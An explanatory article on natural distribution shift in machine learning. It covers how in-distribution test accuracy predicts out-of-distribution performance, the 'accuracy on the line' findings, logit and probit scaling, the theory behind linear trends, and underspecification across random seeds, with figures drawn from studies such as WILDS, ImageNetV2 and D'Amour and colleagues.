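# Reporting robustness to natural distribution shift when choosing between models

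## What is a natural distribution shift, and what does choosing a model involve?

Developers train a machine-learning model on one set of data and then use it on another. A systematic difference between the two is called a distribution shift. The shift is natural if it occurs in real, unmodified data, for example because the new data come from another hospital, a later year or a different group of users. Developers mostly compare models by their accuracy on test examples from the same source as the training data, but the model that is most accurate on those examples may not be the most accurate on data from other sources.

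Wildlife monitoring gives a simple example. Ecologists use image classifiers to sort photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on photographs from ten trap locations in the American Southwest. It named the wrong animal in 19.06% of other photographs from those locations, and in 41.04% of photographs from nine locations that had supplied no training data. Both sets of photographs showed the same species at roughly the same overall frequency, so the change in setting is the likely cause. Cropping each photograph to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations.

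The problem persists in models with much broader training. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports results for CLIP, a widely used model that links images to text, with a small add-on trained on African camera-trap photographs. It scored 84.77% on African data and 16.17% on American data. This test is harsher than the first one because the species change as well as the scenery.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets

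Formally, a source of data is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as a photograph and y is its correct label. The training examples come from the training distribution, D. An in-distribution (ID) test set contains other examples from D that the developers held back during training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set comes from a different distribution, D′. Accuracy on either set is the fraction of examples that the model labels correctly, and it estimates the model's accuracy over the whole distribution behind the set. Chance makes this estimate less precise, but only slightly when the set is large. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way, so chance alone doesn't explain a fall of ten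 points.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, built both sorts of test set for a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts. One of the ten, iWildCam, holds 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps in several countries. They assigned 243 traps to training and 48 others to the OOD test set; the ID test set comes from the training traps, but from different days. A standard classifier reached a macro F1 of 47.0 on the ID set and 31.0 on the OOD set. (F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the model finds with the share of its identifications that are right, and "macro" means that every species counts equally, however rare.)

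Such a gap does not measure the effect of the shift alone, because the new data may also be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which farmers grow more densely in some regions than in others. Densely packed wheat heads are difficult to detect even for a model trained on images from those regions. A cleaner comparison holds the test examples fixed and changes the training data. They did this with Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from five hospitals, by moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. Average accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the shortfall came from unfamiliar data rather than difficult slides. Few developers can run this check, because it needs labelled data from the test distribution.

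In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a distribution shift natural if it relies only on unmodified images. A shift is synthetic if researchers alter existing test images, for instance by adding noise, blur or artificial fog, or by computing tiny pixel changes that make a classifier err (adversarial examples). Synthetic shifts are convenient for experiments because they are easy to produce and exactly defined, but Taori and colleagues found that robustness to them predicts robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. Under their definition, a natural shift can still involve artificial selection. They class a test set called ImageNet-A as natural because nobody edited its photographs, but its makers kept only photographs that one particular model had misclassified, which is not how images from a new camera or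 hospital would be selected.

### Four kinds of change

A shift also has a kind, according to which part of the distribution changes. One can write the joint probability of input and label as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the frequency of each input times the probability of a label given that input, or equally as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses these factors to separate four kinds, with $q$ marking whatever has changed:

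| Kind of shift | Training data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (inputs) | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | $q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ |
| Label shift (label frequency) | $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ | $q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ |
| Concept shift (relation of input to label) | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$ |
| Subpopulation shift (mix of subgroups) | $\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(x,y)$ | $\sum_i \beta_i\, p_i(x,y)$ |

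*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that learned from daytime images and then runs at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same. The cause can be natural or artificial. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) lists corrupted and adversarial inputs under covariate shift, alongside natural and temporal changes.

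*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a hypothetical pneumonia detector whose training data contain 0.1% pneumonia cases. In January, during an outbreak, the same model flags 5% of patients. The disease looks the same as before, so $p(x \mid y)$ has not changed, but a patient with a given symptom is now more likely to have pneumonia. Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.8%; if 5% do, the probability is 30%. A model that learned the 0.8% figure will miss cases in January.

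Under concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of hospital census models, which predict how many patients a hospital will have. During the COVID-19 pandemic, admissions moved sharply toward high-risk patients while people with milder illness stayed away, and the relations the models had learned no longer held. Collecting more data from before the change would not have helped. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets across 86,000 model configurations and found that concept shift was the most common kind, although existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift. A zebra in a photograph keeps its label wherever it stands, so findings from photographs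 may carry over poorly to tables of patients or customers.

Subpopulation shift changes only the proportions of groups in the data. On satellite images, Koh and colleagues report a model with 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. If nine images in ten came from the Americas, its overall accuracy on the two regions would be 53%; with an even split it would be 44%, even though its accuracy on each region is unchanged. This is why they tend to report accuracy on the worst group. The camera-trap shift is more than a change in proportions, because the test locations are missing from the training data. Koh and colleagues call this setting domain generalization.

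Real shifts usually combine more than one of the kinds in the table. New camera traps, for example, bring both new backgrounds and a different balance of animals. According to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, the kinds probably occur together more often than not. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes a case from the pandemic. When new diagnosis codes were introduced, the frequencies of codes and the relations between them changed, and older prediction models lost accuracy.

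### Choosing at three levels

Model selection happens in three stages. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, which is data held back for such decisions. They also compare training runs with different hyperparameters, the settings that training itself does not adjust, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model). Finally, a user compares finished models, which may come from different developers and differ in architecture and training data.

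The number of candidate models grows quickly. For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues tried three learning rates with each of three strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights), and trained for 12 epochs, or passes through the data. Counting one checkpoint per epoch, this gives 108 candidates for a single architecture.

Which model is chosen depends on the validation set. Beery and colleagues saved two checkpoints from every run, one that did best on familiar locations and one that did best on a new location. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues compared selection on ID validation data with selection on data from a separate validation hospital. Models selected on ID data averaged 98.7% on ID data and 65.8% at the test hospital, while those selected on the validation hospital's data averaged 93.2% and 70.3%. This is weak evidence for either procedure, because results at the test hospital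 varied between random seeds by more than the 4.5-point difference. On Amazon reviews and code completion, the two procedures tied on OOD data.

Anyone who selects a model by a single ID score relies on one of two assumptions. The stronger is that future data will resemble the test set, so the score predicts future performance. Recht and colleagues write that this assumption "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning". The weaker is that the models will keep their order even if every score falls, so if model *f* beats model *g* on D, it also beats *g* on D′. Choosing a model requires even less, since only the winner has to remain at or near the top.

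The weaker assumption can hold when the stronger one fails. When Recht and colleagues retested ImageNet models on newly collected images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' order hardly changed. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and ranked third, though it matched the new leader to the first decimal place. AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. A user who had picked the top model by its old score would have overestimated its accuracy but still had a model about as accurate as any tested. In the Camelyon17 averages, by contrast, the procedure with the higher ID score did worse at the new hospital.

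### The standard test sets

ImageNet, long the main benchmark for image classification, is a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by gathering 10,000 new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in a variety of scenes, taken from a few set viewpoints. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues restrict the comparison to those.

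CIFAR-10 consists of very small images in ten classes, taken from a larger collection called Tiny Images. Recht and colleagues took 2,000 new test images from the same collection to make CIFAR-10.1. CIFAR-10.2 is a later reproduction, and CINIC-10 uses the same ten labels for images from ImageNet.

Two WILDS datasets matter here besides iWildCam. In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), the task is to classify the building type or land use in a satellite image into one of 62 categories. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. In Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The training data come from three hospitals, the OOD validation data from a fourth, and the test data from a fifth, whose patches look the most distinctive.

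Koh and colleagues built WILDS from datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy, and left out others on which they did not, including several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews. This selection makes WILDS poor evidence of how often natural shifts cause large losses of accuracy, though it is good evidence that they can.

### Logit and probit scales

Studies that compare two test sets usually plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. On plain percentage axes, a straight line through the points cannot be right across the full range of accuracies. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues fitted new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7. This describes their models well, but those models had original accuracies between 83% and 98%. For a model with an original accuracy of 40%, the formula predicts a new accuracy of −5%.

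Logit and probit scales fix this by stretching the axes near their ends. The logit of an accuracy $p$ is the natural logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The probit, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left.

| Accuracy | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
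| 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |

The step from 95% to 99% accuracy is about four times as long in logits as the step from 50% to 60%. That seems fair, since the first removes four-fifths of the remaining errors and the second only one-fifth. The same change in logits therefore corresponds to different changes in percentage points, depending on the starting accuracy. For example, a shift that lowers every model's logit by 0.8 reduces accuracy from 70% to 51%, from 90% to 80%, and from 99% only to 98%.

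Taori and colleagues use the logit. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the probit, and finds that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy is much closer to a straight line on either scale than on the raw one. The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in (rescaled) OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, when the line accounts for none of the variation, to 1, when every model lies exactly on the line.

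## How well does an ordinary test score predict performance on shifted data?

A model's score on held-out data supports a claim about its performance on more data from the same source. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists sufficient conditions for that claim: the test examples are independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous. A claim about data from a different source needs a further assumption, either that models keep their accuracy or only that they keep their ranking. In experiments on image classifiers, models have mostly kept their ranking but not their accuracy, which is the main argument for choosing a model by its in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

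### Two benchmarks repeated

Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that newer models tended to lose less accuracy on them than older ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images (ImageNetV2). The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while random features, a much simpler method, dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. Researchers had tuned models against the original test sets for about a decade, and many suspected that some of the apparent progress was specific to those images. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had gone through the most tuning. Recht and colleagues could not exclude that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, but an equal inflation would not change the ranking.

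The accuracies depended on a fine detail of data collection, namely how often crowd workers had selected each photograph. Recht and colleagues showed workers grids of candidate photographs, asked them to select those that contained a given object, and recorded the share who selected each one. They then drew three test sets from the same pool. The first, which gave the ImageNetV2 results above, matched the shares in the original test set as closely as possible, and models lost 11.8 points on average. The second contained only photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the average loss was 3.2 points. The third contained the ten most-selected photographs in each class, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points.

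All three procedures are reasonable, and Recht and colleagues removed wrongly labelled images from each set by hand. Yet the choice of procedure changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and networks with similar scores. A user who knows only a model's ImageNet score therefore knows little about its accuracy on other photographs. But on each of the three sets, the models' new accuracies followed a straight line when plotted against the old ones, so the user still has good reason to prefer ResNet-152 to VGG-19. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old images and 67.0% on the new ones, while VGG-19 scored 74.2% and 61.9%.

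### Linear fits on other shifts

A careful reproduction of an old benchmark is a mild shift. Taori and colleagues tested a wider range, running 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including seven natural shifts. They fitted a line, on logit axes, to the 78 models that had neither extra training data nor special training for robustness. R-squared was 1.00 (after rounding) on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on still frames from two video collections. They attributed the noisier fit to categories that correspond poorly to ImageNet's and to the small size of the two video test sets (1,109 and 2,530 images).

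Across these shifts, a newer architecture generally brought about as much OOD accuracy as its ID accuracy predicted. Most of the highly accurate models that rose clearly above the line had learned from much larger datasets. (Effective robustness measures this height above the line.)

Plotting accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet gives a bent line. ImageNet-A's photographs were selected using a ResNet-50 network. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 all scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that point scores rose steeply. The bend comes from how the photographs were selected, so it is poor evidence about other shifts.

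Miller and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models and evaluated them and their checkpoints more than 100,000 times. In the main experiments, all the models for a given shift were trained on data from the same source, but differed in architecture, random seed, optimizer and number of training examples. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. Some of their fits, on probit axes, follow.

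| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R-squared | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 | 92% |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 | 98% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 | 96% |
| iWildCam, after ImageNet pretraining | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 | 89% |
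| iWildCam only | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 | 76% |

Miller and colleagues report R-squared; the last column is a calculation that turns it into a statement about ranking. Suppose the points scatter as in a bivariate normal distribution with a positive correlation. Then, for two models picked at random, the one with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy with probability

$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{1-R^2}.$$

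Even for the weakest fit in the table, choosing a model by its ordinary test score is much better than choosing at random, but the 24% chance of picking the worse model is still a substantial risk.

The camera-trap results also follow two lines, one for networks first trained on ImageNet (pretraining) and one for networks trained only on trap photographs, so ID scores can't rank networks across the two groups. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from more viewpoints than the training traps do, which would help at a trap with an unfamiliar angle. FMoW's satellite images are all taken from above, and there pretraining raised both ID and shifted accuracy but kept models on the same line. For tissue slides from a new hospital, they found no precise line.

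Miller and colleagues varied the hyperparameters, evaluated networks after every epoch, and cut the training set to between 1% and 80% of its size, using CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted data. Each change moved models along the same line relating in-distribution (ID) accuracy to accuracy on the shifted data, with an R-squared of 0.99. They saw the same behaviour on FMoW and several other shifts. Where this holds, the checkpoint or setting with the best ID accuracy will also be the best, or nearly the best, on the shifted data.

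The R-squared of these fits depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. A pool that includes nearest-neighbour classifiers and networks trained on 1% of the data covers a wide range of accuracy, whereas the models on a real shortlist are usually close together. The FMoW fit has an R-squared of 0.984. If a shortlist had a tenth of the original spread in ID accuracy but the same scatter around the line, R-squared within the shortlist would be about 0.38, and the ID score would order 71% of pairs correctly instead of 96%. These mistakes would matter little as long as the scatter is small, because every model on the shortlist would have nearly the same OOD accuracy.

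### Why the accuracies can fall on a line

Older theory gives little reason to expect models' accuracies on ordinary and shifted test data to fall along a line. Its standard results limit the difference between a model's two accuracies, but the limit grows with the distance between the two distributions. For a large shift, it allows almost any accuracy on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues show that a line does appear in one simple case.

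Let there be two equally common classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and let each input $x$ be a list of $d$ numbers. Inputs of one class cluster around a point $\mu$ and those of the other around $-\mu$, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights $\theta$. It computes the weighted sum $\theta \cdot x$ and predicts the class by its sign, so it is right whenever $y(\theta \cdot x)$ is positive. This quantity follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$. The probability that it is positive, which is the classifier's accuracy, is therefore

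$$\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta) = \Phi(m), \qquad m = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and $m$ is the classifier's average margin in units of noise. The probit is the inverse of $\Phi$, so the probit of the accuracy is $m$.

If the shift multiplies the class centres by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, the new margin is $\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}m$. The factor $\alpha/\gamma$ does not depend on the classifier, so on probit axes every linear classifier lies on one line with that slope. Miller and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$ in a simulation. With those values, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy goes from a probit of 1.28 to 0.90 after the shift, which corresponds to 81.5% accuracy. One with 95% ID accuracy goes from 1.64 to 1.15, or 87.5% accuracy. The two stay in the same order because the factor is positive.

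The result also tolerates some movement of the class centres in a random direction. If the shift adds $\beta\Delta$ to $\mu$, where $\Delta$ is a random vector of length one, the new probit gains a term $\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$, which does differ between classifiers. In a space of many dimensions, however, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

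$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ and 95% probability, this is 0.004 on the probit scale for the 100,000 dimensions used in the simulation. With 100 dimensions it would be 0.14, or about four percentage points for a model with accuracy near 76%.

The proof requires that $\Delta$ be independent of the classifier. An adversary who picks the shift after seeing the models violates that condition. Pretraining can also violate it if the extra data contain information about the coming shift, which is consistent with pretrained camera-trap models falling on a separate line.

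A change in the shape of the noise breaks the result even for a simple shift. Let the noise have a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that it is stronger in some directions than in others. The probit of the ID accuracy is then $\theta\cdot\mu/\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$. Multiplying $\Sigma$ by a constant still rescales every classifier's probit equally. Adding the same amount of noise in every direction does not, because it matters most to classifiers that rely on directions with little noise of their own. Take one classifier that uses only a feature with class means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another that uses only a feature with class means of ±0.12 and a variance of 0.01:

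| Classifier | ID accuracy | Both variances multiplied by 1.25 | 0.25 added to both variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the noisy feature | 84.1% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Uses the quiet feature | 88.5% | 85.8% | 59.3% |

Multiplying the variances preserves the models' order, but adding the noise reverses it. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real images. R-squared was 0.44 when they added noise of equal strength in all directions to CIFAR-10 test images, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Users can seldom measure the covariance of future data, so this result is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

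The Gaussian line passes through 50% on both axes, since a margin of zero stays zero. Recht and colleagues describe another model, in which the line need not pass through that point. Each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean $a$ and standard deviation $b$, and each classifier has a skill $s$. The chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s - \text{difficulty})$. Averaged over the images, accuracy is $\Phi\big((s-a)/\sqrt{1+b^2}\big)$. The probit of this accuracy is a linear function of $s$ on any test set, so the probits on two test sets are linear functions of each other. If the mean difficulty is 0.5 higher on the new test set and $b$ is 1 on both sets, a classifier with 80% accuracy on the original set has 69% on the new one.

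*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives an even simpler model, in which the two test sets contain easy and hard images in different proportions. If classifiers' accuracy on the easy images is a linear function of their accuracy on the hard ones, their overall accuracies on the two sets are also linearly related. Both papers use these models to illustrate how a linear relationship could arise. The skill model in particular assumes much of what needs explaining, because a single number for skill means that a better classifier is better on every image.

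### Shared errors

More accurate classifiers mostly get right what less accurate ones get right, plus some more. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and calculated the share of test images that the less accurate model got right and the more accurate one got wrong. The share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. If two models with accuracies of 75% and 80% made their mistakes independently, it would be 15%.

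This matters for ranking because the gap in accuracy between two models is exactly the share of images that only the stronger model gets right minus the share that only the weaker one gets right. The ranking reverses only if the second share grows larger than the first, which takes a large change in these shares if the second starts out small.

Mania and Sra also need the shift to be moderate. They look at models three at a time, and at each pattern of right and wrong answers on which the three do not all agree, and require that no such pattern become much more or less frequent on the new data. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the frequencies fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, apart from a small fixed allowance. They prove that the models must lie near a line when both conditions hold, and they give examples to show that neither is enough by itself:

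- Three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones do. A large shift takes them to 50%, 90% and 90%. The line is gone, although no model has overtaken a better one.
- Three models have the same starting accuracies but make their mistakes independently. A shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 takes them to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model is now the worst.

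The second example is more worrying for model selection. It suggests caution with models that make unusual mistakes, perhaps because they differ from the others in method or training data. Developers can look for such mistakes on an ordinary test set by counting the images that only the lower-scoring model gets right, but they need labelled data from the new source to measure the size of the shift.

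### Training again on a different dataset

In all the experiments so far, models were already trained before being tested on new data. A developer who plans to train a new model also has to choose an architecture, usually by relying on results from someone else's dataset. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this kind of choice by building a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it at the same scale. It has 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The images come from a general web crawl, and a program assigned the labels from captions alone, with no human check.

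Nine architectures, from AlexNet to recent networks, ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet when trained from scratch on ImageNot with equal tuning budgets. Their improvements relative to AlexNet were also similar on the two datasets. Their accuracies were much lower on ImageNot, at roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet.

The agreement is striking, but the nine architectures were landmarks from a decade of rapid progress, so the differences between them were large. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) found less consistent agreement among less distinctive candidates, 500 randomly sampled convolutional architectures, each trained from scratch on several datasets. Architectures with lower error on ImageNet tended to have lower error on a dataset of insects but higher error on one called Powerline. Salaudeen and Hardt themselves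 note earlier work in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to small, older datasets, though the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was strong.

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt concludes that the useful product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, and that the scores do not carry over even between similar datasets. Shirali and Hardt (2023) illustrate the point about scores in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, where they recreated ImageNet by searching captions in a large web collection. The new images within a class were much more varied than the originals, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test AI systems, limits the claim about rankings to models trained on the same data. Hardt does not extend that claim to language model benchmarks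 that combine many tasks.

### Mixed results from larger comparisons

These studies cover a small sample of shifts, many of them variants of ImageNet or CIFAR-10. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) assembled a much broader sample from 36 datasets. They formed 172 pairs, each with one dataset for training and ID testing and another for OOD testing. They took nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on the new task (fine-tuning), varying the settings and the number of examples to obtain more than 31,000 models.

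OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear line for only some of the pairs, such as training on clip art and testing on sketches. For others, nearly all the models had ID accuracy close to 100% but widely varying OOD accuracy, so the points formed a vertical streak and ID accuracy was no help in telling good models from bad. For a third group, including training on infographics and testing on quick drawings, every model failed on the new data, so the choice of model hardly mattered. The rest showed no clear trend, including a pair of camera-trap locations from the dataset of Beery and colleagues.

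Wenzel and colleagues never found higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy going systematically with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, although other researchers have since reported such cases. Wenzel and colleagues recommend maximizing ID accuracy because it predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure they computed on ID data, such as calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy). Accuracy on other OOD datasets predicted it better than ID accuracy did.

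Their averages for the nine architectures show how this advice can be sound even though ID error predicts OOD error poorly on so many single pairs. The architecture with the lowest average ID error (10.1%) also had the lowest OOD error (36.4%), and the one with the highest ID error (14.5%) also had the highest OOD error (44.3%). Among the rest, no architecture with a clearly lower ID error than another had a higher OOD error. Averaging over many shifts removes much of the scatter, but a user who faces one particular shift doesn't get that benefit, and may have a pair for which the ID score is almost no help in predicting OOD error.

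The evidence is weakest where candidates are nearly tied. Ho, Vo and colleagues (*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2025) evaluated 3,000 variants of the vision transformer, a common type of image network, on eight shifted versions of ImageNet, some natural and some synthetic. They compared the rankings by ID and OOD accuracy using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, and describe the agreement as generally "not very high". It was strongest on the mildest shift, a synthetic one. The variants with the best ID accuracy at each model size generally fell short of the best available OOD accuracy.

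A low τ is to be expected with such similar candidates. The variants were parts of three large networks and shared their weights, and their ID accuracies spanned only 1.39 points on average. Even with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, chance alone makes the score of a model near 80% uncertain by about 0.35 points either way. These results are therefore compatible with a close linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy over a wide range of models. But the variants' OOD accuracies spanned 3.80 points on average and as much as 11.85 on one shift, so choosing the wrong model among near-ties can lose several points of OOD accuracy.

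## How can a model with an equal or better test score do worse on shifted data?

Models with equal scores on in-distribution (ID) data can rely on different features of the input, and a shift may make only some of those features unreliable. The ID score then doesn't help in choosing among the models. Researchers call this underspecification. They use the term misspecification when the features that raise ID accuracy are misleading on the new data, so that the model with the higher ID score can do worse there.

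### Many models with one score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start from a model's risk, which is its average loss on a distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every model that a training procedure could return. The near-optimal ones form the set

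$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R_D(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_D(g) + \varepsilon\},$$

where $R_D(f)$ is the risk of model $f$ on the training distribution and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The procedure is underspecified if $\mathcal{F}^*$ has many members. This harms the user only if the members behave differently on other data.

Training lowers the risk on the training examples, and the developer then tests the model on held-out ID data. Neither step distinguishes between the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, so arbitrary details, such as the random seed, determine which one training produces. The seed can set a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. A larger ID test set doesn't solve the problem, because it only measures nearly equal risks more precisely.

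This can happen even when the form of the model is exactly right. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, simulated an epidemic with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $T$. Infections initially grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/T$, so early case counts can be used to estimate that difference but not $\beta$ or $T$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ per day with $T = 10$ days and $\beta = 0.7$ per day with $T = 2$ days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. In this model, the share of people infected at the peak is $1 - (1 + \ln R)/R$, with $R = \beta T$, which is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. In the simulations, the forecast depended on the value of $T$ from which the fitting program happened to start.

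D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. A polygenic risk score is usually a linear model that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Many variants are almost perfectly correlated, so researchers commonly sort them into clusters and use one from each. Using data from a mostly British group of volunteers, they built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with a different random choice of variants. All 1,000 did about equally well on other British volunteers. Their performance on non-British volunteers varied far more, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. The standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than the random choices on British volunteers, but no better on non-British volunteers.

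### Retraining with only the seed changed

Since nobody can list all the near-optimal versions of a deep network, D'Amour and colleagues sample a few by training the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed or a similarly small detail. They confirm that the copies score almost the same on ID data, then run stress tests, which may use shifted data, subgroups of the ordinary test set, or matched inputs that differ in one respect. The results are evidence of underspecification if the copies differ by a meaningful amount, the ID score does not predict the differences, and chance does not explain them. New seeds reach only part of $\mathcal{F}^*$, so small differences between copies do not prove that a training procedure is well specified.

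For ImageNet, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million other images. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
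| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50 copies should differ by about 11 points on pixelated images. On ObjectNet, the only natural shift in the table, the expected difference is about one point for ResNet-50 and two for BiT. The gap between the two networks is 26 points, so a user choosing between them for photographs like ObjectNet's can ignore the seed. A user choosing among copies of BiT may gain a point or so by testing them.

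Chance is unlikely to explain the ObjectNet differences, though. D'Amour and colleagues compared them with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the copies, and obtained p-values of 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT. On ImageNet, the p-values were 0.203 and 0.474, so chance could account for the spread there. The ID score still gave some information about ObjectNet accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.47 among the BiT copies (95% interval 0.13 to 0.71) and 0.22 among the ResNet-50 copies, where the interval included zero.

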